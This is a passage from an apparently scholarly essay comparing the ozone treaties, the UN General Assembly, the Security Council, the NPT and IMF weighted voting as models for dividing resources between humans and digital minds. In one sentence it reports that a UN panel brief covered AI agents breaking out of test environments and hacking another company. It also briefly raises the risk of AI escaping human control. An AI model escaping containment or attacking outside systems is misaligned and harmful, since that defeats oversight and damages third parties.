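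Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, describes the same pressure on consent but has more doubts about the remedy. He has some sympathy for the argument from public goods, but calls it one-sided because it leaves out the question of which decisions belong at the global level at all. Giving up consent also may not lead to a fair vote. In competition law, one of his examples, states have failed to agree on worldwide rules against cartels and monopolies. Instead, the United States and later the European Union have applied their own laws to foreign companies whose conduct affects their markets, which small countries can't do nearly as well. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, highlight his concern that the shift towards informal institutions leads to more hierarchy among states, meaning that strong states may end up making the rules when weak ones lose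 the right to refuse.

Iceland is an exception, but it was claiming waters off its own coast, where a small navy could be effective. A small country has no comparable position from which to enforce a settlement over computing hardware or solar energy.

Guzman's argument is also harder to apply to a division of resources with digital minds, because what counts as a gain is in dispute. With ozone, governments broadly agreed on the gains, such as less skin cancer. If the gains of digital minds count, then giving super-beneficiaries nearly everything could be an enormous Kaldor-Hicks improvement, and the human losers would have no right to stop it. If only human gains count, a rule that gave digital minds nothing might pass just as easily. The test can't settle whose gains count, so states would have to decide that before using it.

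### A state that goes on creating digital minds

Suppose nearly all states ratify a settlement that limits the number of digital minds and reserves a share of resources for humans. One state refuses, and its companies keep creating as many digital minds as they can power. Under the general rule on third states, the refusing state has broken no treaty and may continue unless some other rule forbids what it is doing.

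Several of the ozone tools would be useful here. The parties could restrict trade with non-parties in chips, the machines that make them and equipment for data centres. Recent proposals for governing superintelligence also rely on excluding outsiders from trade. The parties could exempt a non-party that kept to the limits and let inspectors confirm it, which would matter for Taiwan, an important chipmaker that probably couldn't join the treaty. They could give poorer states extra time, and money through something like the Multilateral Fund, so that refusing to join didn't become the obvious way to catch up. They could also adjust technical limits by vote as they learned more, while still requiring ratification for the basic division.

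A few companies supply most advanced chips, as a few once produced most CFCs, so a state that refused to join a treaty and had to import chips would be vulnerable to trade restrictions. But the state that refused might be one of those that control the supply. DuPont supported a worldwide ban on CFCs because it expected to sell the replacement, whereas a company whose business was running digital minds might have nothing else to sell.

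The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be AI that does the same work without having interests that matter morally. If such systems were about as capable, states would give up little by using them instead, and the limits might be as easy to accept as those on CFCs. But nobody has a reliable test for telling the two kinds of system apart, and a state that refused the limits could insist that its systems had no interests. A substitute also wouldn't settle what humans owe to digital minds that already exist.

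Detection would be harder too. CFCs escape into the air, where monitoring stations can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites may be able to see, but neither shows what kind of mind, if any, is running inside. Exports would raise the same problem as the clean circuit boards of 1993, because software written by a digital mind looks much like any other software.

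Delay would also do more harm than it did with CFCs. A small country that kept using CFCs did damage roughly in proportion to its use, and other states could tolerate this while they persuaded it to join. A digital population could grow by using its own output to build more hardware. If the refuser began with 1% of the world's computing capacity and doubled it every year while everyone else stood still, it would match all the others combined in less than seven years. By then it would need their trade much less, so the restrictions would have to work early, when governments would still be arguing about whether digital minds existed.

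## The UN General Assembly: one state, one vote

The parties to the ozone treaties can outvote a state only because it accepted the voting rule when it joined. Nearly every state has already accepted such a rule by joining the United Nations. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, which can adopt a resolution in an afternoon, without ratification, over any government's objections. The Assembly is therefore an obvious candidate to decide for humanity. In late November 2026, one of its committees voted on AI, and the members split badly over a fairly mild text.

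### The vote on the Russian draft

The Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, reports that the draft would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development. The draft also backs the scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI that the UN had recently set up. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph text. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), adds that the draft stresses technology transfer and "digital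 sovereignty".

Most of the reported objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to the procedure. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the United Kingdom said the vote proved there was no consensus.

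In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to delay important decisions. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and this account is at best incomplete, because other countries were uneasy too. Paraguay voted against. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

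The draft passed with the support of 79 states, 41% of the UN's members, because the committee counts only votes for and against. Another 30% of members voted against, 24% abstained, and ten states did not vote.

The population behind each side is harder to calculate, since the news reports name only some of the voters. If all EU members voted together, the opponents that EconoTimes identifies come to 36 states with about 1.1 billion people, or 13% of humanity, and the other 21 opponents would add to this. Among the supporters, Russia, its co-sponsors and Mexico have about 4% of humanity. China, which wants UN-centred rules for AI, presumably voted in favour, which would raise the share to about 21%. If India did too, it would be 39%. India's vote could therefore nearly double the population counted in favour while adding only one vote to the tally.

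The committee's approval is not yet a decision of the General Assembly. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026 and apparently had not yet voted at the start of that month.

Earlier texts on AI had met much less resistance. The Assembly adopted two resolutions in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* notes that both passed by consensus and neither was binding. In 2025, only Argentina and the United States opposed the Second Committee's text on information technology for development (United Nations, 2025). Some of the 57 votes against the 2026 draft were probably votes against Russia as its sponsor, so they don't prove that agreement on AI has collapsed. Still, members divided this way even though the draft didn't call for any of them to give anything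 up.

### The panel, the Dialogue and the absent states

The Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the two bodies that the Russian draft was about, and settled their terms in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments and others discuss policy in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can make rules. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) restates that the underlying agreement covers only non-military matters.

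Even the appointment of the panel's 40 members went to a vote. The Assembly approved them in February 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine abstained. It supported having a panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel has since published a brief on AI agents that broke out of their test environments and hacked another company. It could similarly collect evidence about whether digital minds exist and what they need, but governments would still have to decide how much humans should give up.

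The best argument for working through the Assembly is that most states have been left out of the main AI governance initiatives elsewhere. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). They make up 61% of the UN's members, and each has a seat and a vote in the Assembly.

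Their governments also want to talk about AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate of September 2026, the annual series of speeches by national leaders. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A mention can be a single sentence, though, and leaders who gave their opinions on AI were not offering the Assembly authority over it.

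The United States has ruled out global governance of AI. In 2025 it voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US complaint that the text might lead to "a global governance regime". In September 2026 a White House adviser repeated the warning when the Security Council discussed AI.

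### What the Assembly can decide

The UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss almost anything and make recommendations, which states have no legal duty to follow. But a resolution that nearly every state supports may be evidence of customary international law, and governments sometimes turn one into a treaty, as they did after the Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind.

Ordinary resolutions need a simple majority of the states that vote for or against. "Important questions" need two-thirds. The Charter lists several, including recommendations on peace and security, the admission of members, and the budget. The Assembly can add others by simple majority.

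This procedural choice can determine the result. From 1961 the Assembly treated which government should hold China's seat as an important question. In 1970 a proposal to seat the People's Republic received a majority, 51 votes to 49, but failed because it needed two-thirds. A year later the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against requiring two-thirds, and then seated the People's Republic by 76 to 35. The Charter does not mention dividing resources with another kind of mind, so a simple majority could decide whether a settlement needed two-thirds. The Russian draft on AI would have failed as an important question, because with 136 states voting for or against, it would have needed 91 votes.

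The Assembly's decisions do bind members on the UN's internal affairs, above all its budget. The Assembly sets the total and divides the bill among the members, and a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote. This is the closest any world body comes to having a power to tax, but it covers only the UN's own expenses. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, puts the 2026 regular budget at $3.45 billion, after deep cuts. That is roughly 0.003% of the world's annual economic output, so even the smallest percentages in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would amount to more than the Assembly has ever handled.

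Powerful states have also resisted paying. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations that they considered illegal. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were proper UN expenses. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote under UN rules, but the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost the whole session so that nobody would have to enforce them. In 1985 the US Congress voted to reduce American contributions unless the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The Assembly kept equal votes, but in 1986 it agreed to a budget procedure that relies on consensus. Members that could not collect tens of millions of dollars from a superpower would have little hope of taking a fraction of its energy.

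### South West Africa

The Assembly's strongest precedent concerns South West Africa, now Namibia. Germany lost the colony in the First World War, and in 1920 the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave South Africa a mandate to run it for the benefit of its inhabitants. South Africa later extended apartheid to the territory and refused to put it under the UN's trusteeship system. In October 1966 the Assembly ended the mandate, by 114 votes to 2 with 3 abstentions, and declared the territory the direct responsibility of the UN.

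South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council called its presence illegal and asked the International Court of Justice what the legal consequences were for other states. In 1971 the court advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to withdraw. South Africa and France had argued that the Assembly could only make recommendations. The court agreed in principle but said the Assembly could sometimes make decisions with legal effect within its competence. Ending the mandate fell within that competence because the Assembly had taken over the League's job of supervising South Africa, and South Africa had seriously broken the mandate's terms.

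Both of those reasons depend on the mandate. South Africa held the territory on behalf of others, under supervision, and the Assembly, as supervisor, ended the mandate. States don't hold their farmland, power stations or data centres on those terms, so the Assembly can't revoke their title to them. The Assembly was also trying to give a people control of its own country, whereas a settlement would limit what every people could keep.

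The Assembly went on to claim authority over Namibia's resources. In 1974, the council it had set up to administer the territory decreed that nobody could extract or export Namibian minerals without the council's permission. The decree had very little effect. The Rössing uranium mine, run by a British company, opened two years later and sold its uranium abroad under South African licences. The council sued a uranium-enrichment company in the Dutch courts in 1987, but Namibia became independent in 1990 before the case was resolved. The Assembly's 1966 decision took more than 23 years to be carried out, even though almost every government supported it and the International Court of Justice had upheld it.

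The precedent could still help with accountability, but only after states had accepted a settlement by treaty. If that treaty appointed a trustee for humanity's share and made the Assembly the trustee's supervisor, the 1971 opinion would support the Assembly's right to dismiss the trustee for a serious breach.

A less famous case is a closer precedent for a settlement. When Italy gave up its African colonies in the peace treaty of 1947, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had a year to agree on the colonies' future. If they failed, the Assembly would make a recommendation, which the four powers promised in advance to accept. They could not agree, and the Assembly chose independence for Libya, ten years of Italian trusteeship for Somalia, and a federation with Ethiopia for Eritrea. So the Assembly can make a decision of this kind that powerful states are obliged to respect,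 if those states have first agreed by treaty to let it decide.

The General Assembly also decided Eritrea's future without a referendum there. Ethiopia abolished its federation with Eritrea in 1962, and Eritreans fought for about thirty years before they won independence. The Assembly's legal authority to decide came from the four powers, who could not consent on behalf of the people who had to live with the result.

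### How few people can carry a vote

If every member votes, the two-thirds majority needed on important questions is 129 states. By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 least populous members together have about 720 million people, just under 9% of humanity. They could pass a resolution on such a question against the wishes of governments that represent the other 91%.

Blocking a decision takes even fewer people. When all 193 members vote, 65 votes against are enough to block a decision on an important question. The 65 least populous members have fewer than 80 million people, or less than 1% of humanity. India and China, with about 35% of humanity, have two votes between them. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and one vote, which gives a Tuvaluan roughly 150,000 times the voting weight of an Indian.

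Abstentions lower the numbers further. If 136 states voted for or against, as in the vote on the Russian draft, the 91 smallest states could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than 3% of humanity.

These are the most extreme results the rules allow, and nothing close to them is likely. Small states such as Singapore, Cuba, Norway and Rwanda have little in common as a group and are unlikely to vote together just because their populations are small. Alliances, region and wealth matter much more. The largest bloc, the Group of 77, began with 77 developing countries and now has over 130, including India. It often works with China, and together they have about 80% of the world's people. If the Group's members all voted together, they could pass a resolution on an important question by themselves, and that majority would represent most of humanity.

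But it would leave out the United States, Europe and Japan, which together with China have most of the computing hardware. The Assembly could then vote for a settlement that had a good claim to represent humanity but no power over many of those who would have to carry it out. The vote on the Russian draft showed a milder form of this split, with the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom all on the losing side.

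### Equal states or equal people

The Charter bases equal votes on the "sovereign equality" of the members. The classic argument for this equality comes from the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant is.

The comparison is weak because a state is not a single person. We give the dwarf and the giant equal rights because each has one life and interests of their own. A state has many people in it, and if each of them counts equally, a state with a thousand times as many people as another has a thousand times as much at stake. The philosopher Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that states are not enough like persons to have a right to autonomy simply as states, and that their claims have to rest on justice to the people inside them. If he is right, equal votes need a defence based on what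 they do for people.

A fairly good argument for equal votes is that they protect people in small countries from domination. If votes followed population, the governments of India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could together outvote everyone else. Most small states are former colonies, and their people have reason to fear decisions that large states make for them. An equal vote also gets small states a hearing. Vanuatu, with about 330,000 people, led the campaign that persuaded the Assembly in 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice about states' duties on climate change, and the court answered in 2025 that states have binding duties. Vanuatu would have found it much harder to start this campaign if its vote had been proportional to its population.

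Protecting small states from domination justifies a secure right to object more clearly than it justifies an equal share in imposing decisions on others. The Assembly's rules give small states both. Suppose a settlement had the Assembly divide humanity's share. Two-thirds of the members could vote to give every state the same amount, so that Tuvalu received as much as India. People would then be treated very unequally, even if the governments of most of humanity had voted against it.

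Weighting votes by population would also cause problems. China's government would cast votes for 1.4 billion people who had not chosen it in a free election. Some formulas combine population with other factors, and the International Monetary Fund weights votes mostly by economic size, but once digital minds existed, any formula that used population would have to specify whether they counted. If they did, a state could copy them by the million and raise its voting weight as fast as it could build hardware, and humans would soon lose control of the body meant to represent them. If they didn't, governments would have to agree on who was human enough to count, which would be hard to decide for simulations of human brains.

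Equal state votes avoid this. A country with a billion digital residents would still have one vote. Splitting into more states wouldn't easily get around the rule either, because a new member needs a Security Council recommendation and a two-thirds vote in the Assembly. Digital minds might still come to control some governments from within, and they would need the governments of only 65 very small states to block a decision on an important question.

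A resolution is also easy to undo. The Assembly can reverse this year's decision next year, by the same majority or a smaller one, and it can't prevent later sessions from doing so. That would help if the first settlement turned out badly. But humans who wanted a guaranteed minimum share would have to win the vote again whenever someone proposed to lower it.

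## The Security Council and the nuclear treaty: great powers deciding for all

A state that ignores a General Assembly resolution usually breaks no law. The UN Security Council has more authority, because every UN member has promised to obey it. Five of its fifteen members (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) sit permanently, and each can veto a decision. The Council comes closer than any other body to giving great powers a legal mandate to decide for everyone.

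### How fifteen states can bind the rest

In Article 24 of the UN Charter, the members give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it "acts on their behalf". In Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Article 103 puts these obligations above those in any other treaty, so a government can't refuse a Council order by pointing to a trade agreement.

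The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favor, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to block it can abstain. Any seven members can also stop a decision by withholding their votes, so the elected members have some power if they act together.

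The Security Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can give orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. Nobody outside the Council has to confirm that finding. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Charter does not place the Council above the law, but no court has a general power to annul the Council's decisions.

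Smaller states disliked the veto from the start. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia led an attempt to restrict it, which lost by 20 votes to 10 with 15 abstentions. The American senator Tom Connally told the delegates that if they defeated the veto, they would also have torn up the Charter, and he tore up a copy to make the point. So the Council's authority rests on state consent, but many states consented because the alternative was no United Nations.

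An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, so they can protect their position indefinitely. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* points out that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. India has no permanent seat, and neither does any country in Africa or Latin America. The five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's people, most of them in China. The Council's fifteen members in 2026 together have about 30%.

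The Council has only once taken a percentage of a country's income from a natural resource. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council decided in 1991 that Iraq should pay up to 30% of its oil export revenue into a compensation fund, which paid out about $52 billion and finished its work in 2022. But the Council justified this on the grounds that Iraq was liable for the war. A settlement would limit what countries could keep even though they had done nothing wrong, and the Council could order that only if it found that leaving the resources undivided threatened the peace.

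### Two resolutions for every state

For most of its history, the Council dealt with particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which named no country and had no end date. The Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, to freeze the assets of terrorists and their supporters, and to deny them safe haven. States had 90 days to report what they had done, and a new committee would review the reports.

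The Council took much of this from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing. Only four states had ratified that treaty, and it was not yet in force. The Council made important parts of it binding on all 189 UN members in a single evening.

Few governments objected at the time, and every UN member had sent at least one report within about two years. That is an unusually good response, although a report doesn't prove that a government enforces its laws. The resolution left terrorism undefined because states have never agreed on a definition. Some governments used the gap to pass broad laws against domestic opponents and present those laws as compliance. The committee structure still exists, but agreement has become harder. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members agreed on the text of a statement for the 25th anniversary of the attacks only after tense talks, and that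 it would be the Council's first statement on terrorism in five years.

The second resolution, 1540, followed in April 2004, after investigators exposed a network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad. It required all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States also had to secure the relevant materials and control their export.

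This time governments objected before the vote. The permanent members had spent months negotiating a draft among themselves, and dozens of other states spoke when the Council opened the debate. India warned that if the Council acted as a legislature, it could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, an elected member at the time, argued that fifteen states were not representative enough to make laws for the others. Several states complained that the draft demanded a lot from countries without nuclear weapons and very little disarmament from the countries that had written it.

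The sponsors made some concessions. The final text states that it doesn't change anyone's rights or duties under existing weapons treaties, and the committee that monitors it initially had a mandate of only two years. Pakistan then voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously. About 185 states have since submitted at least a first report. Many still lack some of the laws the resolution requires, often because they have few trained officials, and the gaps are largest for biological materials. The committee can arrange help for these states but can't penalise them.

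Both resolutions show that the Council can legislate quickly, even for states that never ratified the relevant treaty. They are weaker evidence that states would obey an order to share resources. Nearly all governments already wanted to keep money and weapons away from private armed groups, and the new rules did not require them to give up territory, energy or income.

### Unequal rights in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

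The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is closer to a settlement, because it permanently divides something valuable among states on unequal terms. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials.

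In return, states without nuclear weapons may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and every party promises in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring these negotiations to a conclusion.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, mainly because of cuts by Washington and Moscow. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have never opened joint negotiations on abolishing their weapons. All five are modernising their arsenals, and China is rapidly enlarging its own. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

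The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. This gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, since they could threaten to let it lapse or to renew it only for short periods. At the 1995 conference, Canada gathered more than 100 sponsors, over half of the parties, for an indefinite extension. The opponents could see that they would lose, and the conference extended the treaty without a vote. Like an ozone adjustment, the decision bound every party without a new ratification.

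The states without nuclear weapons received several promises as part of the same package. One was a treaty banning all nuclear tests. States concluded it in 1996, but it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Another was work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which has made almost no progress. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years, and such disputes have made agreement difficult. The 2015 conference failed over the Middle East, and Russia blocked the final document in 2022 because of language about a Ukrainian nuclear plant its forces had occupied. When the parties met again in New York in April 2026, they had not agreed on a final document since 2010. Even a successful conference can't change the division of rights, because an amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

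India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, and together they have more than a fifth of the world's people. India has always called the treaty discriminatory. It tested weapons in 1998 and faced sanctions. In 2008, under American pressure, the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on trade with states that don't accept full inspections. India didn't have to disarm or join the treaty, so the states that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade could reasonably feel cheated.

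Frustrated governments have tried to act without the nuclear powers. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The NPT's defenders can still point to a large benefit. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of the weapons also held the number down, but the world would probably be more dangerous if every state had refused unequal terms.

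A great-power settlement could easily copy the NPT's cut-off date, for instance by letting only states that already ran digital minds create more. That would reward the states that moved first. Governments that expected the cut-off would also have a reason to create digital minds before it, whether or not they could treat them well.

The 1995 extension made the nuclear treaty permanent, which removed a protection for weak states. When a treaty expires, strong states have to win their agreement again. So even if states permanently guaranteed humans a minimum share of resources, they might do better to renegotiate the division among countries every few decades.

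### Special responsibility

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, gave the best-known defence of great-power rule in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull thought that a great power needs more than military strength. Other states must recognise that it has special rights and duties, and its own leaders and people must accept them. By this standard, Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany were not really great powers, because their neighbours never accepted that they had these rights and duties.

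Bull thought that great powers contribute to international order in two ways. They manage their relations with one another by preserving a balance of power, controlling crises and limiting wars. They also use their superiority over other states to settle or contain conflicts that would otherwise drag on. Because states are so unequal, a few can do this without consulting the rest. But the great powers keep their position only if others regard it as legitimate, so they have to avoid flagrantly disorderly behaviour and satisfy at least some demands for change.

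The argument about enforcement is strong for a settlement. The United States and China have much of the world's computing hardware and can inspect or cut off many of those who run the rest. If they agreed on limits, most other states would have to adapt. Two governments could also agree much faster than 193, which matters if digital populations can double every year.

Strength may therefore give the great powers a responsibility to act, just as the only good swimmer on a beach has a responsibility to help someone who is drowning. But helping doesn't entitle the swimmer to decide what the rescued person owes. Similarly, the great powers might have a duty to enforce a settlement without any special right to choose its terms.

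### Self-dealing, accountability and deadlock

States that write rules for everyone tend to exempt themselves. The NPT lets its five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons for now, and the veto lets each of them block any Council order against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommendations for a peaceful solution, but not from votes on binding measures. If the five decided on humanity's share through the Council, each could block any proposal that required too much of its own companies. Bull recognized this danger in a 1980 article, where he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might be "the great irresponsibles".

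People outside the permanent members have few ways to correct the Council, but one is to challenge in court how its decisions are carried out. In 2001 the Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and European governments froze his assets without letting him see or answer the evidence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that this violated his basic rights, and annulled the European law that froze his assets as it applied to him. Under pressure from this ruling, the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review such cases, and it took Kadi off the list in 2012. But the court could only strike down European law, and someone in a country without strong courts would not have had this remedy.

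Since 2022 the General Assembly has also held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The member has to hear the criticism, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto.

The veto also produces deadlock. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine that eleven members supported. In December 2021 it vetoed a resolution, supported by twelve members, that would have treated climate change as a matter of security. India, then an elected member, also voted against the climate resolution, arguing that climate policy belonged in the UN climate talks, where every country takes part. A settlement made by the Council would face the same objection, with more at stake.

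A Security Council resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member can veto that vote. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto". In the 1990s the United States and Britain used it to keep sanctions on Iraq long after other members wanted to relax them. An open-ended Council resolution on humanity's share would be much harder to undo than one from the General Assembly. That might protect humans against digital minds, but it would also let one permanent member hold everyone to a division that had turned out badly.

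### The Council's briefing on AI

As president of the Council, France held a briefing on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which would bring it within the Council's remit. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), the ambassador of Liberia, an elected member, went further and claimed that the Council's remit covers any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability. A remit that broad could include digital minds.

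The heads of AI companies asked governments to act. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that the most important decisions can't be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and need democratic processes and accountable governments. Two of the Council's five permanent members, China and Russia, don't hold free elections, so the Council is not well suited to provide them.

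Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists narrower proposals from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He wanted agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and common standards for testing models. The ban would be close to resolution 1540, which already requires states to outlaw private work on biological weapons, whatever tools people use. If the Council ever legislates on AI, it will probably start with such a ban.

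The United States ruled out anything more ambitious. The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). At the briefing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A country that receives benefits this way depends on American goodwill and has no right to them.

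China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and said AI was the common wealth of all humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. According to Xinhua, he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and developing countries to have more say. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had initiated in Shanghai. His language resembles the common heritage principle, but he proposed no formula for sharing and did not offer to put China's own AI industry under anyone else's authority.

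Xinhua reports that Russia said each state should decide on its own controls and any international dialogue should work by consensus. France and the United Kingdom wanted common global rules. So at least two of the five permanent members opposed binding international control of AI, and one would have been enough to stop it. Positions had hardly moved by 24 November, when the Council held an open debate on technology and conflict. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu again called the UN the main channel. The General Assembly committee's split vote on AI came the same month.

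### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

While their diplomats disagreed in New York, the US and Chinese governments were preparing a separate deal. By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, he and Trump had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials had already discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

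The result was modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, wrote on the last day of the visit that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthrough, though some experts valued working groups that could stop a crisis from escalating.

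The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. It had not yet taken place by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to help each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

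Bull would have recognised this as crisis management between great powers. Two governments need no mandate from other countries to warn each other about accidents, because doing so takes nothing away from anyone else. The announced terms cover incidents, risks and benefits, but not whether an AI system could have legal standing or moral claims, or how much of the world's resources should stay with humans.

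At the same summit, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran must never acquire a nuclear weapon, although both their countries have them. Iran had accepted that restriction when it joined the NPT, but no state has accepted a duty to follow a decision by the United States and China about digital minds.

If the dialogue grew into a settlement, the countries that wrote it would contain about a fifth of humanity. Only the Americans, about 4% of the world's people, could vote their government out over the terms. Other countries would have less influence than they have in the Security Council, where seven elected members can together block a decision by refusing to vote for it.

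## The International Monetary Fund: votes by weight

Tuvalu has the same vote as India in the General Assembly, and only five governments have a veto in the Security Council. A body can also use a formula that gives every state some votes and large states more. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries running short of foreign currency, has weighted votes this way since the 1940s. It has 191 members, almost as many as the UN.

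### How a member gets its votes

Every member of the Fund has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The quota is the member's subscription, which determines how much money the member must provide and influences how much it can borrow. The SDR, the Fund's unit of account, was worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024.

Tuvalu's quota of SDR 2.5 million gives it 25 votes, and its 1,452 basic votes bring its total to 1,477. The United States' quota of about SDR 83 billion gives it 829,942 votes, and it has the same 1,452 basic votes. The IMF (2025) counted 5,041,052 votes in all at the end of April 2025.

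When the Fund began, each member had 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11% of the total. That number didn't change as quotas grew, so by the early 2000s basic votes had fallen to about 2%. A reform agreed in 2008 fixed them at 5.502% of all votes, the figure the IMF (2010) used in its tables for the next round of changes. Growth in other countries' quotas can no longer erode the share that small members get from basic votes.

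A formula guides the size of each quota. The IMF combines four measures, each expressed as a country's share of the world total:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

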